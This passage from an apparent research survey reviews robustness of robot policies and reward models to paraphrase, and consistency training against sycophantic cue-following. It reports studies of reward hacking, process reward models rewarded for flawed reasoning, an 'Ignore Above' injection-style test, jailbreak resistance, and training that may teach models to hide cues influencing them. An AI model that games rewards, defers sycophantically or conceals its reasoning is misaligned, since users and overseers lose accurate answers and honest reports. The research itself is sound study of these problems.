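*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) tested a different ability, whether a policy changes its behavior when the instruction asks for something else in the same scene. The policy π0.5 succeeded on 93.8% of the standard LIBERO episodes but only 21.4% of episodes with new tasks. When the instruction named a new place to put the object, π0.5 never succeeded. This agrees with Li and colleagues' probe, in which π0.5 completed the original LIBERO-Spatial task in 72.4% of episodes despite a wrong instruction.

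Paraphrases alone are unlikely to fix this problem. Every paraphrase has the same target action, so a policy that can identify the task from the scene can still ignore the instruction. Hou and Zhao instead added demonstrations of new tasks, which raised success from 3.75% to 90% when they trained on a single task. With five new tasks, success rose only from 0% to 28%, and mixing in the 40 standard tasks reduced it to 4%.

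Changing the model's architecture may also reduce the need for paraphrases. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, argue that policies often keep the meaning of a paraphrase internally but fail to turn it into the right action. They gave a policy called VLA-Adapter a separate text encoder that processes the instruction without the image, and retrained the part that chooses actions. Success on LIBERO-Para rose from 46.8% to 70.9% without training on paraphrases. The stronger π0.5 improved only from 73.6% to 75.6%. Yin and Zhang did not train either policy on paraphrases for comparison, so it is unclear whether changing the architecture works better than training on paraphrases, or whether the two would work well together.

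## Paraphrased responses in reward models

A reward model scores the quality of a response to a prompt. Developers use these scores to train language models, by making high-scoring responses more likely, or to pick the best of several responses when a model is in use. Most reward models are language models fine-tuned on people's ratings of responses or their choices between two responses.

Sensitivity to wording can do more harm in a reward model than in an ordinary classifier. If a reward model gives slightly higher scores to answers in a certain format, a model trained on those scores will tend to adopt the format whether or not it improves the answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of a sound response and one that exploits such a weakness. The models scored the sound response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average, compared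 with 50% for random guessing.

### 28 changes that should not affect a ranking

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) measured this sensitivity by altering RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Each RewardBench item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and a reward model is right if it scores the better one higher. The paper looks at rankings because a change such as putting both responses in quotation marks might reasonably lower both scores but should not reverse their order. It measures robustness by the drop in accuracy from the original items to the altered ones.

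The benchmark has 28 transformations in three groups. Nine controlled transformations use fixed templates, ten naturalistic ones imitate everyday noise such as typos, and nine targeted ones apply only to code, mathematics or safety. One controlled transformation, Ignore Above, quotes the better response at the start of the prompt and adds an instruction to ignore it. In RewardBench's mathematics items, the better response always puts its final answer in a box and the worse one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swap Format, a targeted transformation, switches the two formats.

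These are some of Wu and colleagues' results for one widely used reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. The accuracy on originals varies because some transformations apply to only some of the items.

| Transformation | Group | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of every text | Controlled | 91% | 92% |
| Ignore Above | Controlled | 91% | 82% |
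| Keyboard typos | Naturalistic | 91% | 87% |
| Paraphrase | Naturalistic | 91% | 75% |
| Letters replaced by look-alike characters | Naturalistic | 90% | 59% |
| Swap Format | Targeted | 95% | 73% |
| Worse program appended to the better one, and vice versa | Targeted | 93% | 15% |

Paraphrasing hurt most of the tested reward models more than typos did. Romanou and colleagues found the opposite when language models answered benchmark questions. One possible reason is that some paraphrases changed which response was better. A language model that rewrites both responses may fix a fault in the worse one or add a fault to the better one. Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample of the altered items by hand.

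### Two ways to train on a paraphrase

To make reward models more robust, Wu and colleagues used HelpSteer2, a set of open-ended conversations with human ratings. They paraphrased each response with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 in three ways. In the table, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, ỹ is the paraphrase, and s is the human rating.

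| Method | Loss for one example |
|---|---|
| Standard | (r(x, y) − s)² |
| Plain augmentation | (r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, ỹ) − s)² |
| Score penalty | (r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))² |

Plain augmentation treats the paraphrase as another rated example. The score penalty is a consistency penalty that doesn't directly compare the paraphrase's score with the human rating. Its strength, α, was 10 in the main experiments.

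The two methods have more in common than the formulas suggest. Write a for the score of the original response, b for the score of its paraphrase, and m for their average. Then the loss for plain augmentation is

(a − s)² + (b − s)² = 2(m − s)² + ½(a − b)²

With squared error, plain augmentation already penalizes the difference between the two scores, but weakly. It weights the squared difference a quarter as much as accuracy, while the score penalty weights it ten times as much as accuracy. The experiment therefore compares a weak pressure toward equal scores with one about 40 times as strong. Suppose the human rating is 3. A model that scores the original 3 and the paraphrase 1 has a loss of 4 under plain augmentation and 40 with the score penalty. A model that scores both 2 has a loss of 2 under plain augmentation and 1 with the score penalty.

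All the reward models were trained for two epochs with a batch size of 128. The two methods that use paraphrases process about twice as much text per epoch as standard training. If the batch size counts paraphrases separately, they also take twice as many steps. Wu and colleagues do not describe a control that trains for longer on the original data, so extra training could explain part of the difference from the standard model. It is less likely to explain the difference between plain augmentation and the score penalty, because both used the same paraphrases for the same number of epochs.

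### Results by category

RewardBench has four categories: Chat, Chat Hard (conversations where the responses differ subtly), Safety (whether to refuse a request) and Reasoning (mathematics and code). The last two columns separate paraphrases, the kind of change used in training, from all other transformations.

| Category | Method | Originals | Altered items | Drop on paraphrases | Drop on other transformations |
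|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6 | 78.3 | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| | Plain augmentation | 93.0 | 80.8 | 3.1 | 12.7 |
| | Score penalty | 90.5 | 82.6 | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 6.6 | 17.1 |
| | Plain augmentation | 67.5 | 54.6 | 6.8 | 13.3 |
| | Score penalty | 66.4 | 57.7 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6 | 75.3 | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| | Plain augmentation | 79.8 | 72.6 | 2.4 | 7.4 |
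| | Score penalty | 78.9 | 73.1 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6 | 65.9 | 4.9 | 21.9 |
| | Plain augmentation | 85.2 | 67.0 | 4.9 | 19.3 |
| | Score penalty | 84.9 | 69.1 | 5.5 | 16.6 |

The drop on unseen transformation types shrank in every category, most with the score penalty. Wu and colleagues present this as evidence that robustness to paraphrases generalizes to quite different changes. They also report that the score penalty roughly halved the drop on Chat Hard.

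### Where a smaller drop comes from

As with the code models, part of a smaller drop can come from lower accuracy on the originals:

reduction in drop = gain on altered items + loss on originals

The next table splits each method's improvement over standard training in this way. Some rows are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Category | Method | Reduction in drop | Gain on altered items | Loss on originals |
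|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Plain augmentation | 3.1 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| | Score penalty | 7.4 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Chat Hard | Plain augmentation | 3.7 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| | Score penalty | 7.9 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Safety | Plain augmentation | 2.0 | −2.7 | 4.8 |
| | Score penalty | 3.4 | −2.2 | 5.7 |
| Reasoning | Plain augmentation | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| | Score penalty | 4.9 | 3.2 | 1.7 |

On Chat Hard, lower accuracy on the originals accounted for nearly all of the apparent benefit of plain augmentation and more than half of the apparent benefit of the score penalty.

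Wu and colleagues recognize that robustness has to be judged alongside quality. They argue that accuracy on altered items is a better guide to quality than accuracy on the originals, because reward models may have overfitted to RewardBench. On the altered items, training with the score penalty produced the best reward model in three categories, with gains of 3.2 to 4.3 points. But these models were trained on HelpSteer2 and had little chance to overfit to RewardBench, so their lower accuracy on the original items probably reflects some real loss of quality.

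On Safety, the standard model was the most accurate on both versions. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model did not learn to be more robust on safety examples because HelpSteer2 contains no explicit ones. They acknowledge that Reasoning improved even though the dataset contains no explicit code or arithmetic either. The explanation also doesn't fit the results on Safety, where the drop in accuracy between versions did shrink, especially for paraphrases. The unexplained result is that the model became worse at ranking the original safety responses.

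Oddly, training on paraphrases made the model worse at ranking paraphrased responses in the Chat Hard category. Subtracting the drop from the accuracy on originals gives an accuracy on paraphrased items of about 64% for the standard model, 61% with plain augmentation and 60% with the score penalty. The gains came entirely from other transformations.

Ignore Above, a transformation that looks nothing like a paraphrase, may account for much of the gain on Chat Hard. Across RewardBench, accuracy on it rose from 28.2% without the penalty to 65.8% with α = 10, while accuracy on the originals fell only from 85.5% to 82.6%. Chat Hard has 19 transformations, so if the gain there was similar, Ignore Above alone would raise the average by two points, more than half of the total gain of 3.6. Raising α to 20 increased accuracy on Ignore Above to 72.0% but lowered accuracy on the originals to 80.2%.

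Reward models can also score reworded answers consistently and still judge them badly. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) studied process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. Rewording a solution or changing its length usually moved the scores of two such models by less than 0.1. Yet one of them gave high scores to solutions paired with an unrelated question, and both missed some of the false assumptions the researchers had inserted. When the researchers trained a small model on competition problems using only these scores, the reward rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. One reward model encouraged elaborate but flawed reasoning, and the other encouraged very short answers with almost nothing to mark wrong.

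### Models aligned with the penalized reward model

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the score penalty leads to better responses. In one test, a language model wrote 64 responses to each prompt and the reward model picked the best. In another, the researchers fine-tuned the language model on responses picked this way. Other language models then compared the results with those obtained with the standard reward model, and preferred the responses obtained with the penalized one in up to 59% of cases.

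The advantage is less certain when the responses are similar in length, which matters because such judges tend to prefer longer responses. The table gives the penalized model's win rate for pairs that differed in length by at most three tokens.

| Test | Judge: Llama-3-70B | Judge: Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 64, RewardBench prompts | 58% | 50% |
| Best of 64, UltraFeedback prompts | 57% | 54% |
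| Fine-tuned model, RewardBench prompts | 52% | 47% |

Each figure is based on 100 to 250 pairs, so the margin of error is roughly 6 to 10 points. The more favorable judge is also the model that wrote the training paraphrases. The researchers did not compare the score penalty with plain augmentation here, so it is unclear whether the penalty improved the final responses more than augmentation would have.

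Adding a penalty at either of two strengths did not measurably help Li and colleagues' robot policy, but training on the copies alone had already removed nearly all of its performance drop. In reward models, the copies alone left most of the drop, so a stronger method had more room to help.

### Adding edits that change quality

A developer can combine examples that teach a reward model what to ignore with others that teach it what to notice, as with counterfactual edits in natural language inference. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) does this with two kinds of added pairs.

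For the first kind, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or conciseness. It then rewrites a good answer to worsen one of these qualities, or a bad answer to improve one, so the better answer in each pair is known. For the second, the researchers attach two existing answers to an unrelated question. In one example, two answers about the themes of a seventeenth-century comedy appear under a question about computer cables. Both answers are now equally useless, so the correct label is a tie, and any difference in score must come from features such as length or formatting.

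Let Δ be the score of one answer minus the score of the other, and let σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the first answer is better, the loss is −log σ(Δ), which falls as its lead grows. For a tie, the loss is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This is lowest when the scores are equal. It is 0.69 at Δ = 0 and 1.13 at Δ = 2.

The researchers also tried labeling an answer and its paraphrase as a tie, but they warn that paraphrasing can accidentally change an answer's quality. Pairing old answers with a new question avoids this risk because the answers stay unchanged, and this method gave the best results on RewardBench. The best results on reWordBench came from rewriting the worse answer to match the content of the better one and labeling that pair a tie.

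The table shows the accuracy of reward models based on Gemma-2-9B and trained on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. RRM is an earlier method that adds responses taken from other prompts. Wu and colleagues had not released their altered items, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark with advice from them.

| Training | New UltraFeedback pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
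| Standard | 74.6 | 79.1 | 61.5 |
| RRM | 74.8 | 83.5 | 65.7 |
| Causal rubrics | 74.0 | 85.5 | 69.8 |

Here accuracy rose on both the original and altered items. The accuracy drop can also hide an improvement. In the table, the drop (the second-to-last column minus the last) is about 18 points for both standard training and RRM, even though RRM was four points more accurate on each benchmark.

Srivastava and colleagues report gains on 21 of 23 transformations, with a median of 5.6 points, for a version of the reward model that compares two answers directly. Accuracy rose by 28 to 51 points on three jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a model break its safety rules, and these gains raised the average to 9.1 points. Accuracy fell by 31 points on programs with other code appended.

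More data alone probably does not explain the gains. Srivastava and colleagues report that their method kept a similar advantage when they gave RRM 25% or 50% more data to match the resources their method used. Results on RewardBench were much worse when they edited superficial features such as emoji, length and formatting instead of the listed qualities. A model trained with the reward model's preferences also benefited. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended responses, was 59.9%, compared with 56.2% for RRM and 52.4% for standard training.

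The rebuilt benchmark independently confirms that reward models are sensitive to surface variation, but it does not replicate the score penalty, which was not among the main methods compared.

Both approaches assume that style is irrelevant to quality, which is not always true. *RMGAP* (2026) includes one prompt asking for a precise legal definition of armed robbery and another asking for an explanation suited to teenagers at a safety workshop. A reward model that scored a terse, formal answer and a casual one equally would fail on both prompts. Causal rubrics may have this problem to some extent. On RewardBench 2, a newer test, the method had the best overall score, but its accuracy on precise instruction following was 31.9%, compared with 33.8% after standard training and 37.5% with RRM.

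## Prompts with misleading hints and the loss of useful ones

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Suppose a model correctly answers the mammal question with C, penguin. If the user adds "I believe the answer is B", the model may switch to B, the bat. The added sentence is a cue, which is text that suggests an answer without giving evidence for it. Developers can train a model to ignore cues much as they train it to ignore typos or irrelevant details such as a museum's opening hours.

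Cues in a prompt are sometimes right, and a selective model would use those while resisting wrong ones. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) point out that four such training methods had been tested by their developers only with wrong cues, which cannot show whether a model is selective.

### Training on the model's own answers

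The oldest of the four is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), from *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024). The developer asks the model a question without a cue and records its answer, then adds a cue to the question and trains the model to give the recorded answer. This is ordinary training on transformed copies, except that the target comes from the model and may be wrong.

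| Answer to the clean question | Cue added | Target | What the copy teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (right) | "I believe the answer is B" | C | Resist a wrong cue |
| D (wrong) | "I believe the answer is B" | D | Resist a wrong cue |
| D (wrong) | "I believe the answer is C" | D | Resist a correct cue |

In the bottom row, the user could have corrected the model, but the copy teaches it to keep its mistake.

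BCT doesn't need correct answers, so developers can use it on unlabeled questions. In the original tests, training against one kind of bias also reduced eight others. But the method needs a version of the prompt without the cue, and one doesn't always exist. For example, a model may favor options in certain positions, and a prompt can't list options without putting them in some order.

Using the model's own answers also keeps the targets up to date. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a fixed set of targets can go stale. If the developer changes the guidelines for how the model should respond, training on old targets teaches the model the old policy. If an older, weaker model wrote the targets, training on them can make a newer model less capable. BCT avoids both problems because the developer generates new targets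 from the current model just before training.

### Matching internal states and answer rates

The other three methods make different things equal.

| Method | What should be the same with and without the cue |
|---|---|
| BCT | The text of the answer |
| Activation consistency training (ACT) | The model's internal state after every layer, at the tokens that follow the cue |
| Attention consistency training (AttCT) | How each attention head spreads its attention |
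| Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) | How often the model's answers name the cued option |

Irpan and colleagues introduced ACT after an experiment on a small model, Gemma 2 2B. They ran the model on a prompt with a cue but overwrote its internal states with those from the clean prompt. It then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. Overwriting only one layer gave 65%. ACT trains the model to produce the clean states by itself. Its loss is the average, over layers and tokens, of

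‖h(prompt with cue) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

where h is the internal state of the model being trained and h₀ that of the original model. The average covers only the tokens after the cue, because training became unstable when it covered all of them.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttCT. For each token, an attention head computes a set of weights, adding up to one, for how much that token draws on each earlier one. AttCT penalizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these weights with and without the cue, over the tokens that the two prompts share. This constrains which tokens the model draws on but does not directly constrain its answer.

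RMCT, from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), uses reinforcement learning. The model answers a question many times with the cue and many times without it. Let p be the share of answers that name the cued option when the cue is present, and q the share when it is absent. In the version that Gupta and colleagues ran, the reward for an answer to the prompt with the cue is

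−(p − q)(y − p)

where y is 1 if the answer names the cued option and 0 if it does not. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, naming the cued option earns −0.16 and any other answer earns +0.24. Once p equals q, every answer earns zero.

RMCT rewards only the final answer and leaves the rest of the response unconstrained. BCT instead trains the model on whole responses that it wrote without seeing a cue, so they never mention one. This could teach a model that explains its reasoning to stop mentioning cues that still influence it. RMCT does not directly encourage this, although its developers warn that rewarding only the final answer does not guarantee that it won't happen.

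### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

Irpan and colleagues tested BCT and ACT on several open models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. In the training prompts, the user said they preferred a wrong answer. The test used MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, both with wrong suggestions and in its normal form. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percent:

| Training | Avoided sycophancy | MMLU accuracy, no suggestion |
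|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 90.3 |
| BCT | 89.2 | 89.1 |
| ACT | 86.7 | 87.8 |
| Preference optimization | 73.0 | 89.6 |
| Old targets from GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.4 | 66.4 |

(Preference optimization trained the model to favor its answer to the clean prompt over its answer to the prompt with the suggestion.)

On Gemini, BCT reduced sycophancy a little and lowered accuracy by about a point, while ACT's gain was within the margin of error. Gemini already avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, so it had little room to improve. Gemma 3 27B's rate of avoiding sycophancy rose from 67.8% to 79.5% with BCT and 80.1% with ACT, and its accuracy on the normal questions improved slightly. Consistency training can also make models more resistant to jailbreaks.

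The old targets, which came from the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowered Gemini's accuracy by 24 points. In separate experiments with targets from models one generation old, accuracy was only 0.5 to 1.6 points lower than with fresh targets. Fresh targets therefore seem to matter most when the alternative is badly outdated.

### Four methods on the same training questions

In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues reported the first comparison of all four methods on the same data. They trained Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggested answer. The suggestion was wrong about 80% of the time. They ran each method with its developers' settings, so the number of updates varied and small differences in the results mean little.

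The test used new questions and six types of cue. One was the trained cue, a suggested answer. The other five were:

- an earlier turn in which the model appears to have already chosen the cued option
- a distracting fact about the option
- an argument for the option
- solved examples that include the test question with the wrong answer
- solved examples in which a small square marks each answer, with the same square next to a wrong option in the test question

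The table shows how often a wrong cue made a model give the cued answer, among questions it answered correctly without a cue. The columns for new types show averages over the five cues above.

| Training | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, new types | Llama, trained cue | Llama, new types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 42.1% |
| BCT | 11.6% | 42.1% | 35.0% | 42.1% |
| ACT | 24.1% | 47.9% | 23.6% | 32.6% |
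| AttCT | 25.7% | 48.6% | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| RMCT | 9.1% | 28.2% | 4.2% | 18.8% |

Every method made the trained cue less effective, but the benefit carried over only partly to new types of cue. BCT made both models more vulnerable to arguments for a wrong option. On Llama, these arguments succeeded 51% of the time before BCT and 74% after.

RMCT transferred best to new cue types, though its result on Gemma is partly an artifact of a preference for answer D. After RMCT, Gemma answered D to 54% of questions that had no cue, and a model that usually answers D will seldom follow a cue pointing to A. When Gupta and colleagues allowed for this preference, RMCT's advantage over BCT nearly disappeared on Gemma, but RMCT kept a clear lead on Llama.

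The weak transfer seems to conflict with earlier reports. In Gautam and colleagues' held-out test, a cue made Llama 18 percentage points more likely to give the cued answer before AttCT and only half a point more likely afterward. However, Gupta and colleagues found that this test used new questions with the same cue wordings as in training, so it did not measure transfer to new wordings. The broader transfer first reported for BCT is harder to explain, but that recipe varied the cue's position and was designed for models that reason before answering, whereas Gupta and colleagues' models gave only a letter.

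A matched control for BCT used the same targets but removed the cues from the prompts, so each model trained on its own answers to clean questions. This reduced how often Gemma followed the trained cue from 49.0% to 23.7%, about two-thirds of the improvement from BCT. For Llama, the rate rose from 55.5% to 59.2%. Extra training on a model's own answers can therefore explain much of BCT's effect on Gemma, but none of its effect on Llama.

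### Correct cues lose as much influence as wrong ones

To compare correct and wrong cues fairly, Gupta and colleagues used questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue, both before and after training. Each cue came before the answer options and suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. The table shows how often the model gave the suggested answer before and after training.

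| Model and method | Correct cue | Wrong cue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% |
| Gemma, ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% |
| Llama, BCT | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Llama, ACT | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Llama, AttCT | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Llama, RMCT | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Misleading and correct cues lost about the same amount of influence under every method. This analysis was exploratory, but the researchers had predicted that every method would make models follow correct cues less, and this happened in every run.

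Averaged over several cue positions, RMCT lowered Llama's following of wrong cues by 38 percentage points and its following of correct cues by 47. Llama answers about 55 of 100 questions correctly without a cue. By a rough calculation, the training protects about 21 of those 55 correct answers if users always suggest a wrong answer, and prevents about 21 of the other 45 answers from being corrected if they always suggest the right one. The gain and the loss cancel when users are right about half the time, and users who are right more often than that would get better answers from the sycophantic model.

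The result may not be limited to small models. Gupta and colleagues cite another study in which two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, trained with a target equivalent to BCT's, agreed less often with users who suggested the correct answer.

### Cues after the answer options

All the training cues came before the question. Gupta and colleagues then moved the cue to three other places in the prompt and measured how much each method reduced the original tendency to follow wrong cues.

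| Model and method | Before the question | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95.1% | 88.5% | 40.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemma, ACT | 92.0% | 79.1% | 12.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91.2% | 78.4% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92.4% | 91.8% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| Llama, BCT | 72.0% | 45.5% | −15.2% | −20.7% |
| Llama, ACT | 92.5% | 69.8% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
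| Llama, AttCT | 92.0% | 66.5% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama, RMCT | 97.3% | 92.3% | 74.7% | 61.5% |

For most methods, the benefit had largely disappeared by the end of the prompt, and BCT made Llama follow late cues more than before. RMCT on Llama was the main exception. (Gemma's figures for RMCT after the options again come mostly from its preference for D.)

Late cues were also more persuasive to begin with. Gemma originally followed 49% of wrong cues placed before the question and 88% of those at the end. This does not explain why the methods worked less well on late cues, because the gap remained among cues that had been about equally persuasive. Among those, ACT on Llama removed 82% of cue following when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after them. Unfamiliar wording mattered much less than position. When cues came before the options, the methods worked about as well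 on new wordings as on familiar ones.

A test with new phrasings of the trained cue can greatly overestimate robustness if the cue always stays in the same place. Varying the position in training helps but has drawbacks. BCT with cues at all four positions reduced the following of late cues by 93% on Gemma and 55% on Llama. On Llama, however, the reduction for cues before the question fell from 72% to 38%, and on both models correct cues lost even more influence than with ordinary BCT.

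### Why the objectives reward ignoring the cue

All four objectives compare a model's behavior with and without the cue, and none of them uses the correct answer. A model that ignores every cue does as well as possible on all four, because it gives the answer BCT recorded, has the same internal states and attention weights as on the clean prompt, and names the cued option equally often with and without the cue. A model that followed only correct cues would do worse, because it would be penalized whenever a cue led it to fix a mistake.

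Of the 1,213 cues in the BCT training data, 239 named the correct answer. The training targets contradicted 144 of these correct cues for Gemma and 114 for Llama.

Gupta and colleagues also examined a few attention heads that carry the cue's influence to the answer. Resetting these heads to their values on the clean prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining cue-induced errors, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The training apparently weakened the cue's effect without removing the mechanism behind it.

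They then tried two kinds of BCT target that take the cue's correctness into account. The first, Bayes-BCT, treats a cue as evidence that is right with probability r. It multiplies the model's original probability for the cued option by r, and each other option's probability by (1 − r)/(K − 1), where K is the number of options. It then rescales the results to sum to one and samples a target. With four options and r = 0.8, an option that originally had a 20% chance becomes the target 75% of the time when it is cued. An r of 0.8 was generous for training data in which only a fifth of the cues were right.

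The second, gold-gated BCT, uses the correct answers. It keeps the model's own answer if that is right, replaces a wrong answer if the cue is right, and drops all other examples. Every target is therefore correct. These are the results on Gemma, averaged over the four positions:

| Targets | Fall in following wrong cues (points) | Fall in following correct cues (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
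| Ordinary BCT | 30.4 | 38.4 | 1.26 |
| Bayes-BCT, r = 0.8 | 19.1 | 27.6 | 1.45 |
| Gold-gated BCT | 22.9 | 24.3 | 1.06 |

Gupta and colleagues had decided to call a method selective only if the ratio of the second fall to the first was 0.5 or less. Both new targets preserved more of the influence of correct cues, but mainly because they weakened the whole effect. On Llama, neither clearly reduced how often the model followed wrong cues.

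The failure of gold-gated BCT is surprising, since its examples show exactly the desired behavior. It may have failed because these small models cannot reliably tell when their own answer is wrong, so they have no good basis for deciding when to accept a correction. The examples were also unbalanced. According to the paper, roughly 550 of Gemma's targets kept its own answer and only 144 corrected it.

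Reinforcement learning may work better. Gupta and colleagues report that another group rewarded correct answers on prompts whose cues were right half the time, and that its models kept their performance when the cue was right. Developers could also try edits that change the label, like those used in natural language inference. For example, they could add a sound reason to the user's suggestion and change the target to match.

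### Models that are already sycophantic

Consistency training can also strengthen an existing fault in a model. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) made models sycophantic before applying consistency training, by fine-tuning them on arithmetic problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. After this fine-tuning, the models tended to confirm wrong answers too.

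ACT raised the sycophancy rate by 18.8 percentage points on average and lowered it in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10.0 points on average but lowered it in 7 of 20 runs, so its effect is less certain. Africa and Mani explain that the models' answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic already, and consistency training reinforced this. Why those answers would be sycophantic is unclear, since a clean prompt contains no opinion to agree with. However, the sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, which the models may also have used on clean prompts.

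The same methods greatly reduced a different fault, the exploitation of flaws in how a model's work is graded. In models trained to do this, ACT lowered the rate by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses behavior that varies from prompt to prompt and amplifies behavior that is already stable. In support, they found that two models' outputs differed about ten times as much for this exploitation as for sycophancy.

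These results do not contradict the reductions in sycophancy found elsewhere. Irpan and colleagues started with models that usually behaved well on clean prompts, and they acknowledge that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe if it did not usually behave well on those prompts. Africa and Mani found amplification mostly in base models, which have had no instruction tuning. Across methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in base versions of Llama and hardly changed in instruction-tuned ones. Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy by other means before consistency training and testing the model again afterward.

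### The case for optimizing consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train for self-consistency much more widely. They point out that many faults are invisible in any single response. A sycophantic answer, for example, can look reasonable until someone compares it with the answer the model gives to a user with a different opinion. Ordinary training scores each response separately, so it doesn't measure this difference.

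They also argue on practical grounds that checking whether two answers agree is often easier than writing the right one, and that a language model can do much of the checking. The same training tools could then address sycophancy, sensitivity to paraphrase, social bias and contradictory factual claims.

Pres and colleagues warn that a model could satisfy a consistency objective with vague, overcautious answers, and that too much consistency could make it rigid where context should matter. They therefore recommend limiting how far the model can drift from its original behavior, or combining consistency with an ordinary training objective, as developers of reward models do when they add a score penalty to an accuracy loss. They also cite Africa and Mani's result as a risk.

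The gold-gated targets included information about which answers were correct, as an ordinary objective would, but the models still did not become selective. Part of the difficulty is that Pres and colleagues define sycophancy with a rule that requires equivalent answers whatever preference the user reveals, so a change of answer counts as a fault even when the user's suggestion is right. Their framework also allows rules under which the answer should change. A developer could require the same answer when a user only states an opinion and a different one when the user gives a good reason, but would have to decide which suggestions contain a good reason for each example.
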